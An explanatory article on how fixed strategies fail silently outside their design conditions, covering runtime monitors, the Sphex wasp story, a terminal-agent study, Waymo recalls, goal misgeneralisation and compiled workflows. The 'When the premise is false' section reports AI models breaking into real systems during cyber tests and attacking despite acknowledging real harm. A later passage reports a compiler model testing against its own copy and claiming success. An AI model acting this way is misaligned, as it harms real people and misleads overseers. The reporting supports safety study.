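# Detecting when a fixed strategy no longer fits its conditions

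## What it means for a fixed strategy to leave its design conditions

A fixed strategy is a rule for choosing actions, set before deployment and left unchanged while it runs. It works only under its design conditions, which are the circumstances, stated or unstated, under which its makers built it and showed that it worked. When those conditions stop holding, the strategy keeps producing actions, and they may look normal. If every action looks valid and no signal shows that the task is going wrong, the failure is silent.

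The clearest example of a fixed strategy is a hand-written program. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the Kubernetes operator, a program that manages software running on a cluster of computers. It compares the cluster's state with the state the developer asked for and, where they differ, applies a known series of corrections. The developer worked out in advance which actions the program should take for every observation. Foster puts robots that follow predefined trajectories and automated trading systems in the same class.

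The procedure can also come from an agent's past runs. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) starts with records of a language-model agent completing a chore, such as moving the wake-up alarm half an hour later and switching off the rest. A compiler turns those records into a graph of steps, which an engine then runs without the agent. The compiler gets no description of the task, so the workflow contains only what the compiler could infer from the recorded runs. The workflow's design conditions are whatever was true in those runs, including things no one noticed.

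A frozen policy is a fixed strategy that was learned, such as a neural network whose weights no longer change. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in images from an aircraft's approach, so that a landing system can work out where the aircraft is. They trained it on 6,410 images of 22 runways, then kept its weights fixed. This network only perceives, and something else steers the aircraft, but the definitions also apply to policies that act.

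### Fixed at which level?

A system with frozen weights does not necessarily follow a fixed strategy. A deployed large language model has frozen weights, but given a goal, some tools and a record of what has happened so far, it can make a plan, find that a step failed and make another plan. This is an example of runtime judgement, which means choosing or revising the course of action during the task, whether a model, a planner or a person does it.

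Research on in-context reinforcement learning makes the point exact. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, normally by updating its weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without any such update, by conditioning on their own history of actions and observations. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy as

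π_θ(a | o, C), with θ fixed at test time,

which is the probability of an action a given the current observation o and a context C of past experience. The weights θ are the same at every step. The context changes, and the behaviour changes with it. A prompt alone does not qualify, on their definition: the context has to carry evidence from which the model can change its later decisions.

π_θ is itself a rule settled in advance, since it maps histories to actions and the map never changes. "Fixed" therefore means little unless the level is specified. The language-model agent revises its plans, but its map from histories to plans is a frozen policy with design conditions of its own. Run and Ding's survey is largely about how those conditions lapse. Rewards, demonstrations and memories from before a change in the environment stay in the context, so the agent keeps acting as if the old situation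 still held.

Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures through parameterized policies and planners to open-ended generators of plans, with each step leaving more of the behaviour to be decided at run time. A real system can combine several of these levels. The alarm workflow may call a model at one node to identify which alarm the user means, but the model can choose only among candidates that the graph declares, and the graph still sets the order of the steps. The level matters because engineers can inspect and test a fixed plan before deployment, but if an agent will create its plans after deployment, they have to test whatever generates those plans.

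### Three senses of "outside"

Someone who says that a system has left its conditions may mean any of three things, which Dario and colleagues separate.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from car safety, and the European aviation regulator has adapted it for machine learning. The runway detector's ODD has four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, meaning it is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on its sideways angle, roll, pitch and yaw. The whole runway must be visible. It must be a clear day, without fog or rain.

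An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data, whether or not the strategy handles it well. The boundary is not sharp. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear at which step the photographs became OOD.

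An input is out of model scope, or OMS, if this particular model gets it wrong, however ordinary the input may be. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where X is the set of possible inputs and Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. Everything outside D_f is out of scope, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those inputs and no others. The scope belongs to one model. Train another on the same data and both the scope and the ideal monitor will probably differ.

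This is the cleanest of the definitions but the hardest to apply, because computing D_f requires the correct answer to every input, and anyone who had those answers would not need the model. It also requires a standard for what counts as correct. For example, Dario and colleagues accept a detection only if the area shared by its box and the true runway box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes cover. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the same network would have a larger scope. For a strategy that takes a sequence of actions, the natural equivalent of D_f is the set of situations from which it completes its task.

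None of the three implies another. For example, the ODD rules out an approach from just outside the cone, but the public image set that Dario and colleagues started from had plenty of such views. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images were inside the cone. A network trained on the whole set would have been trained on similar views and might well locate the runway. Even their own network, trained only on images from inside the cone, was right on more than three quarters of the test images from outside it.

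Suppose the approach is perfect and the day is clear, but the camera has developed some electronic noise. The ODD has no entry about the camera. The image is unlike the training data, but the network may still get it right. When Dario and colleagues added mild noise to their test images, the network got 68% of them right.

Other errors come with no warning sign in the input. On the unaltered test set, 12.7% of the images passed both the check against the cone and a check for unusual appearance, but the network still misclassified them. Guérin and colleagues report a starker case, in which an image classifier mislabels 127 of its own 50,000 training images, even though these are as in-distribution as any input can be.

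Dario and colleagues' diagram does not show part of this. They draw the training distribution inside the ODD because engineers generally collect data to represent a domain they have already specified, and they draw the model scope inside the ODD too. They acknowledge that in theory the ODD and the training distribution need not be related.

### Changed conditions and failing strategies

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a strategy and the data it receives in deployment. A strategy can work or fail with or without a shift, so there are four cases.

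| | Strategy works | Strategy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions unchanged | Normal running. An alarm is a false alarm. | Failure within the design conditions. Silence is a miss. |
| Conditions changed | Harmless shift. An alarm is a needless alarm, and counts as false. | Harmful shift. Silence is a miss. |

A harmful shift is one that lowers performance by more than a chosen tolerance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) works out a threshold for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. With 1,280 test samples, a fall in accuracy of more than about 4.8 percentage points is too large to attribute to sampling noise at 95% confidence. Shifts that cause a larger fall count as harmful and the rest as benign, so an alarm on a benign shift is a false alarm. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray by chance, and it shrinks with the square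 root of the sample size. Four times as many samples would halve it to 2.4 points, even if users tolerated just as much error as before. The threshold therefore shows how small a fall the test can detect, but how large a fall users can tolerate is still an open question.

Needless alarms get less attention than they deserve. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that existing monitors, whether they measure the shift itself or the disagreement between models, are not guaranteed to avoid raising alarms over harmless changes.

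A monitor watches a running strategy and can raise an alarm. Its miss rate is the share of real failures on which it raises no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a failure on which it raises one. Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images, so their figures must be converted to get these rates. Their network errs on 20.2% of the test images. With an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor all running, the monitors catch errors on 9.7% of all images, miss errors on 10.5%, and reject another 31.1% on which the network was right. The miss rate is therefore 10.5/20.2, or 52%, and the false-alarm rate is 31.1/79.8, or 39%. The OMS monitor alone has a false-alarm rate of only 8%, but it misses 80% of the errors.

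A false-alarm rate should also be reported with a note on whether conditions had changed in the runs used to calculate it. About half of the false alarms in that 39% came from the ODD monitor, on images from outside the cone that the network handled correctly. The table counts these as needless alarms, but a certification engineer could reasonably disagree, because no one has guaranteed that the detector works outside the cone, and the ODD monitor is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions the guarantee covers.

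In that experiment, each image is judged separately. When a monitor follows a stream of data to look for a lasting change, timing also matters. Detection delay is the time or number of runs between the change and the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) guarantees a limit on false alarms and, within that limit, minimizes the average time to detect a harmful shift. A system's fallback is what it does after an alarm. It may stop, switch to another controller or ask for help; the runway system discards the image.

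### The wasp at her burrow

Long before neural networks were common, writers on minds and machines often used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of a fixed strategy outside its conditions. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge described this in a 1963 book on the brain, adding that the routine once ran forty times without variation. Douglas Hofstadter retold the story in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, according to World Wide Words, and Daniel Dennett followed with "sphexishness" in 1984.

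In this version of the story, the wasp's routine is a clear example of silent failure. Its design condition is that a cricket stays where the wasp leaves it. When the cricket is moved, each of the wasp's actions is still valid, but nothing in the routine detects that the burrow is still empty.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original observations and found that observers did not usually see endless repetition. The forty repeats come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who first reported the test in 1879. Fabre also described another colony of the same species, where after two or three rounds the wasps seized the cricket and dragged it straight in. In the United States, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and each time she broke out of the loop after at most seven repeats. Later observers got up to twenty repeats from one related species and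 only three or four from another. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a systematic trial of 31 wasps, in which each wasp's prey was moved fifteen times. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching and four did not finish for other reasons. The popular story is therefore wrong to treat rigid wasps as the rule, although they were a sizeable minority in Brockmann's trial.

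The repeated visit may not be a mistake. Some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they would have to learn a new movement to skip it. Brockmann thought the habit was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can jam in the tunnel. She also listed six natural causes of missing prey, and on sandy slopes caterpillars slide away. A displaced cricket may therefore be well within the conditions for which the routine evolved, and an observer cannot tell from the repetition alone whether it is.

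In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied another digger wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*. They offered paralysed caterpillars to mothers who had come back to inspect their young. Before the inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. Unlike in the cricket test, nobody moved the prey, but what the wasp finds in the nest evidently changes what she does next. The University of Exeter reports that digger-wasp mothers can remember up to nine nests at once, and that they change the order of feeding when one of the young dies.

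## How fixed strategies fail when an assumption stops holding

These failures are easier to trace in computer tasks than in wasps, because an experimenter can change one fact and leave the rest alone. Suppose a program counts the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files and writes the totals to a summary. It searches for each word with grep, a standard text-search command. This works because the files store text as UTF-8, with one byte for each English letter, though the program's instructions never mention the encoding. Then the logs start to arrive in UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so grep no longer finds any of the three words. The program writes three zeros to the right file, in the right format, and finishes without an error.

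Every command worked as documented. grep would have reported a missing file, but zero matches is a valid result, and no later step compares the totals with the logs. A changed fact produces an error only if an operation that depends on it fails visibly. If someone had locked the output folder instead, the first attempt to write there would have failed with an error message. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends less on how serious the change is than on which step it affects, and even a program's own checks can fail to report a problem.

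Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, gave this task to language-model agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Such agents can replan but do not always do so. In one run, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, got the zeros, flagged them as suspicious, searched again in much the same way and concluded that the logs contained none of the words. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

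### Breaking one assumption on purpose

Singh and colleagues built their tests with a pipeline called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection. They write a task as

T_base = (I, E, G),

where I is the instruction, E is the software environment and G is a script that grades the result. A successful run τ depends on a set of assumptions A(τ, E) that the instruction does not state. AGNI takes one of them, α, and builds an environment E′ in which α is false. The altered task is

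T_novel = (I, E′, G),

with the same instruction and the same grading, and the agent gets no warning.

GPT-5.5 fills every role in the pipeline. It first attempts each task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if no attempt passes. It then reads the task, a reference solution and all eight transcripts, and lists the assumptions behind the solutions. For each assumption, it cites evidence from the transcripts and notes what an agent would have to notice if the assumption failed. An assumption may concern what the agent will see, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the environment responds to a command. The model proposes five small changes for each category that applies. It then filters out duplicates and implausible proposals and builds altered environments, each with a new reference solution.

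A change is kept only if the new reference solution passes and the old one fails. GPT-5.5 must also pass at least once in eight fresh attempts, which shows that an agent can solve the altered task without being told about the change. Finally, the model reviews those attempts step by step and rejects the change if any run passed without adapting, or if any run, even a failed one, tried to cheat the grader.

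The study allows a direct comparison between the agents and a fixed strategy. A saved script of the reference solution would pass every original task and, by design, fail every altered one. Nearly all of the agents' successes on the altered tasks therefore depended on judgement at runtime. Some agents passed without touching the altered component, but these runs made up at most 2.7% of any model's successes.

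Seven models attempted each task five times. The table shows how many percentage points each model's pass rate fell, with the rates before and after the change in brackets. The pairs of tasks came from Endless Terminals (140), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87).

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
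| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
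| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

Scores on the original tasks poorly predict scores on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beats Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scores more than 12 points below both on the altered versions. In points, scores fall least on Terminal-Bench 2, partly because the models solved fewer of the original tasks there. As a share of the original score, the average fall is 37% on Endless Terminals, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.

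These figures don't estimate how often agents fail when real software changes. AGNI selected changes that break the reference solution, and Singh and colleagues then sampled the pairs to cover a range of difficulty. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausible they were in practice. GPT-5.5's own scores also benefit because AGNI discarded any change that GPT-5.5 could not overcome at least once.

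### From noticing to diagnosing

An agent might fail an altered task because it has not detected the change or because it cannot adapt to it. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues rewrote the instruction to state the change without giving advice. On Endless Terminals, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task, but no model fully regained its original score with the rewritten instruction.

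A GPT-5.5 judge labelled each step of each run to show where the discovery broke down. It looked for signs that the agent treated the evidence as unexpected, worked out the cause, and changed its method in a way that cleared the obstacle. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs, and xAI's Grok-4.20 did so in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 found the cause in 78.5% of runs and cleared the obstacle in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 found the cause in only 55.3% and cleared the obstacle in 47.1%.

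The two models seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5.5 failed 25.5% of the runs, and in 19.4% of runs the judge saw no sign that it had recognised anything unexpected. Unnoticed changes could therefore account for about three quarters of its failures, but less than a third of Grok-4.20's. An alarm that signalled only that something had changed would probably help GPT-5.5 more, because Grok-4.20 had usually detected the change already.

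Weaker models also tended to retry approaches that had failed. Grok-4.20 did this in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini did it less often than Grok-4.20, but after a retry, it retried again at the next step half the time.

Other runs ended despite visible evidence of an error. One task required exactly three configuration files, one for each software release in a spreadsheet. The altered spreadsheet repeated its header row before the last release, so a script that skipped only the first line treated the repeated header as a fourth release and wrote a fourth file. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B attributed the extra file to a blank line without opening the spreadsheet, tried to delete a file under the wrong name, saw that there were still four files and declared the task complete. In another run, the same model read the spreadsheet, found the repeated header and rebuilt the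 files correctly.

Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the change in conditions before revising its method. GPT-5.5 passed 96% of the runs in which it diagnosed the change first and 68% of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. For Mistral-Large-3, the figures were 57% and 16%. This does not prove that diagnosis causes success, because a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

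More reasoning between actions helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.5% on the altered tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored almost four points lower at high effort.

### Training on broken assumptions

Ordinary training widened the gap between scores on original and altered tasks. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on unaltered terminal tasks. Its score on the original Endless Terminals tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its score on the altered ones rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%, so the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points. Training improved the model's performance on the original tasks much more than its ability to detect changes.

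They then replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, keeping the total the same. The score on altered test tasks rose to 27.6%, with almost no loss on the originals. When the training set contained both the original and altered versions of the same tasks, the score rose to 29.5%. The benefit barely carried over to TB-Lite, where the same model's score on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

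Training the model to label the purpose of each action as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify produced a larger gain, raising the score on altered tasks to 37.9%. Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly did not help much. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled an action as diagnosis or revision. The model then soon followed 88.2% of failed commands with such a label, up from 31.5%, but its score on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on the labels and commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right.

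### A driver fixed between releases

Each release of Waymo's robotaxi software is in one sense a fixed strategy. The cars choose each manoeuvre in response to traffic, but the way the software recognises a construction zone, and the weight it gives to a row of cones against other hazards, stay the same until Waymo releases an update. Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, include dated examples of releases that did not suit road conditions.

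NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a freeway lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events. On 16 June it began releasing software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

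The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a later recall report, number 26E086, which lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

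Waymo filed two recalls within days of California barring it from the state's freeways, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerns closed lanes. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic, because the cars did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. The recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

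Coned-off lanes and traffic police are ordinary parts of driving, so a fixed strategy can meet conditions it was not designed for even when nothing unusual happens. An update replaces one fixed strategy with another, and its makers may not learn which unstated conditions the new one depends on until the next incident. The incident counts alone cannot establish whether any release was worse than the one before, because that comparison also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

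In another recall, the car detected the hazard but did not respond adequately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a robotaxi that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down instead of stopping. The software kept the car moving even though robotaxis can stop and wait for help.

### When the premise is false

An instruction can supply the assumption that fails. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July Anthropic had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated, but in September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards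 that belief. When investigators showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual outputs from its run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The investigators also restarted the run from intermediate points with clearer signs of reality. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that no one had authorised the attack.

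A separate incident suggests that the false premise is only part of the explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the attack rate did not fall.

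The model may not have believed the statement. The replays were in fact simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But they also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Disbelief cannot easily explain those cases. A monitor that detected the false premise and told the model about it would not necessarily have changed what the model did.

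### When the skill survives and the goal does not

In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent stays competent outside its design conditions but pursues a goal that differs from the intended one, because the two goals led to the same behaviour in training. In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When they moved it, the agent still jumped the gaps and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

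The coin's position is an unstated condition, like the encoding of the log files. When the coin is at the end of every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the rewards alone which of the two its makers wanted. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Without such levels, the failure is hard to spot from the agent's movements because it plays as confidently as before, and a monitor that looked for hesitation or clumsy play would miss it.

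Later in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues collected further cases in a paper also called *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept receiving penalties, even though its observations included the reward. In another, they prompted Gopher, a language model, with examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown numbers. When given a problem with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question before answering.

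*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The paper identifies eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and editing these channels partly steered the agent. The network seems to have learned several goals rather than a single wrong one, and which goal it followed depended on the situation.

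*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines why training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Training usually maximises the average reward. If a fraction p of the training levels separates the wrong goal from the intended one, and pursuing the wrong goal reduces the reward by at most c in each of those levels, the average falls by at most p × c. With p = 0.01 and c = 1, the loss is at most 0.01, which is small enough for imperfect training to leave in place. The paper's alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between the best reward the agent could have got in a level and the reward it did get. A loss of 1 in a single level then counts in full, however rare such levels are.

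They proved that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average performance, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted misgeneralisation better than standard training did, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. These methods also need some possible levels where the goals call for different behaviour, so they cannot correct the problem if the goals agree in every level the designers allow.

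## Deciding in advance or deciding at run time

Agents that could replan passed many of the altered terminal tasks, and a saved script would have passed none. Engineers still have good reasons to use a script. An agent has to work out what to do on every run, which takes time and money, even though nothing has changed in the great majority of runs. A script costs almost nothing to run, its owner can read and test it before it touches anything important, and it handles the same input the same way every time.

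A fixed strategy can also be useful because it influences other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a buyer haggling over a house who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. The buyer would lose the bet by paying more, so a seller who knows about it has a reason to accept that price. The bet works only because the buyer cannot reconsider, and he loses the house if the seller has a better offer. An agent that can revise its plans at any moment has trouble making such a commitment believable.

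### Workflows compiled from an agent's runs

The compiler that García-Carrasco and colleagues use to turn an agent's recorded runs into a graph of steps shows how large the saving can be. They classify the steps by what each can produce. An EXECUTE node runs ordinary code, such as a call that sets an alarm. In a DECIDE node, a model answers one question by choosing from a closed set of answers, such as the genres in a music app. In a GENERATE node, a model writes freely, for example to draft a message. Free text never selects the next step, and the run fails with an error if a model gives an answer outside the permitted set.

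This may also make the system harder to hijack. Foster lists adversarial content redirecting an agent's behaviour as a recurring failure of deployed agents. A malicious instruction hidden in an email can do less harm if it can only change the answer to one multiple-choice question.

The tests used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and three chores: following the artists in a genre who have enough followers, moving one alarm and switching off the rest, and deleting songs released before or after a given year. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did each chore 14 to 17 times, and the same model then compiled the recordings into workflows. On 30 new instances, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent 29 times. The median run cost $0.000023 for a workflow and $0.002276 for the agent, 98 times as much. It took 0.6 seconds for a workflow and 46 seconds for the agent, about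 76 times as long.

Nearly all of this saving comes from dropping the agent's loop, in which the model rereads a growing record of its work at every step. The agent used about 90,000 input tokens per run, and the workflow used 452. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave the DECIDE questions to a large general model instead of a small specialised one, the cost rose sevenfold but was still a twentieth of the agent's. The song workflow needed no model because ordinary code could extract the year and the comparison from the request. The researchers also tried putting all the recordings into a prompt and asking a model to write a new script each time, which also solved all 30 instances but cost three times as much as the agent.

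Building a workflow costs money as well, since someone has to pay for the recorded runs and for the compiler. If this comes to C, and one run costs a with the agent and r with the workflow, the workflow has paid for itself after

C / (a − r)

runs. C was between 6 and 13 cents and compiling took three to five minutes, so break-even came after 50 runs for artists, 41 for alarms and 31 for songs. Each chore had only 24 to 27 distinct instances in the study, fewer than it would need to break even. The saving therefore depends on how often people make the same request.

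A reviewer can count the model calls in a graph before running it and see which branch follows each answer. This makes mistakes easier to find but does not prevent them. In one compilation during development, the compiler made a private copy of the artists in the recordings, tested the workflow against that copy and reported that it worked. Another workflow made every change correctly but never signaled that the task was finished. García-Carrasco and colleagues addressed both problems by adding rules to the compiler's documentation.

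A given workflow follows the same graph on every run, but recompiling from the same recordings can produce a different graph. Three compilations of the artist chore had 20, 15 and 19 nodes. All three passed the ten test instances, but an engineer who recompiles after a change will have a new program to review.

The study does not test changed conditions. Every wording of a request in the test set also appeared in the recordings, and only the users, databases and dates were new. The closest experiment gave the compiler a single recording. The alarm workflow then passed 4 of 10 instances and the song workflow 2 of 10, because the compiler had treated details of that one request, such as moving the alarm earlier, as part of the general procedure. With three recordings, both workflows passed all ten. Three were enough here because they showed everything that varied in these chores. If requests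 vary in a way that the recordings do not show, the workflow will keep failing on them.

### Procedures trained into a model

A company can also set a procedure in advance by training a small model to follow it. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) drew flowcharts for booking travel, supporting Zoom users and processing insurance claims. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large Anthropic model, write thousands of sample conversations that followed paths through each chart, then trained models of 3 or 8 billion parameters on these conversations. In use, the small model gets a one-line prompt and no flowchart.

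They compared it with two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly. One put the whole flowchart in the model's prompt. The other used an orchestrator, a program that passed the model one step at a time. The small models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than the whole-flowchart version. A judge model marked 5.5% of the small model's travel conversations as failures, against 24% for the orchestrator. The rates were 9% and 17% for insurance, and 11% and 9% for Zoom. The whole-flowchart version scored higher than the small models on task success in all three domains, for example 4.78 out of 5 against 4.47 for insurance.

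These scores do not measure everything a customer would care about. In one of the published conversations, the small travel model recommends the Gion Festival in Kyoto and places it in late May or early June, but the festival is in July. The evaluation also missed this silent failure. The judge gave the conversation full marks for task success, and the accuracy criterion covers only whether the agent used the customer's own details correctly.

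The claimed break-even point, within 500 conversations in every domain, holds for Zoom only near the low end of the $50 to $80 set-up cost that Dennis and colleagues estimate. A Zoom conversation costs about $0.103 with the whole-flowchart version and $0.0003 with the small model, so recovering $50 takes about 490 conversations and recovering $80 takes about 780. The running costs also assume a busy server. At their rate of $2.50 an hour, renting a graphics processor round the clock costs $60 a day, about the same as 580 Zoom conversations with the large model.

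When the procedure changes, they estimate that generating new conversations, retraining and running a quick check takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight H200 processors, or three to four hours on a single A100. The estimate doesn't include the time the old procedure keeps running before someone notices the change and redraws the flowchart.

### A rough comparison of costs

A simple model shows how much that delay matters. Fixing the strategy is cheaper when

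w + h(DL + R) < a + eL.

On the left, w is the cost of one run of the fixed strategy and h is the chance, per run, that its conditions break. After a break, the strategy fails D times before anyone notices, each failure costs L, and the repair costs R. On the right, a is the cost of one run with runtime judgement, and e is its extra error rate on cases where nothing has changed. The model assumes breaks are too rare to overlap and leaves out the cost of building the first version.

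This example uses w = $0.00002 and a = $0.0026, which are close to the average costs in the AppWorld study, and R = $0.10, roughly what it cost there to record and compile a workflow from scratch. It assumes that each failure costs $1, about the value of a few minutes of somebody's time. The table gives the longest average interval between breaks at which runtime judgement costs no more than fixing the strategy in advance. At longer intervals, fixing it in advance costs less.

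| Failing runs before anyone notices (D) | Runtime judgement errs on an extra 1% of ordinary runs | Equal accuracy on ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 runs | 430 runs |
| 10 | 800 runs | 3,900 runs |
| 100 | 8,000 runs | 39,000 runs |

At one run a day, a fixed strategy with the 1% advantage is worth using even if its conditions break about every three months, as long as someone notices after one failure. If it takes a hundred failures to notice, the conditions have to hold for about 22 years. Cutting D by a factor of ten makes the strategy worth using in conditions that break almost ten times as often. No realistic reduction in w could do the same, because w is already close to zero.

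The saving on running costs matters little unless failures cost almost nothing. When a failure costs far more than a run or a repair, the inequality reduces to roughly hD < e, so fixing the workflow in advance is better if its failures after breaks are rarer than the extra mistakes of runtime judgement. If L is zero, the condition becomes 1/h > R/(a − w), which is the break-even formula again. A workflow that needs 50 runs to repay its cost then needs its conditions to last at least 50 runs on average.

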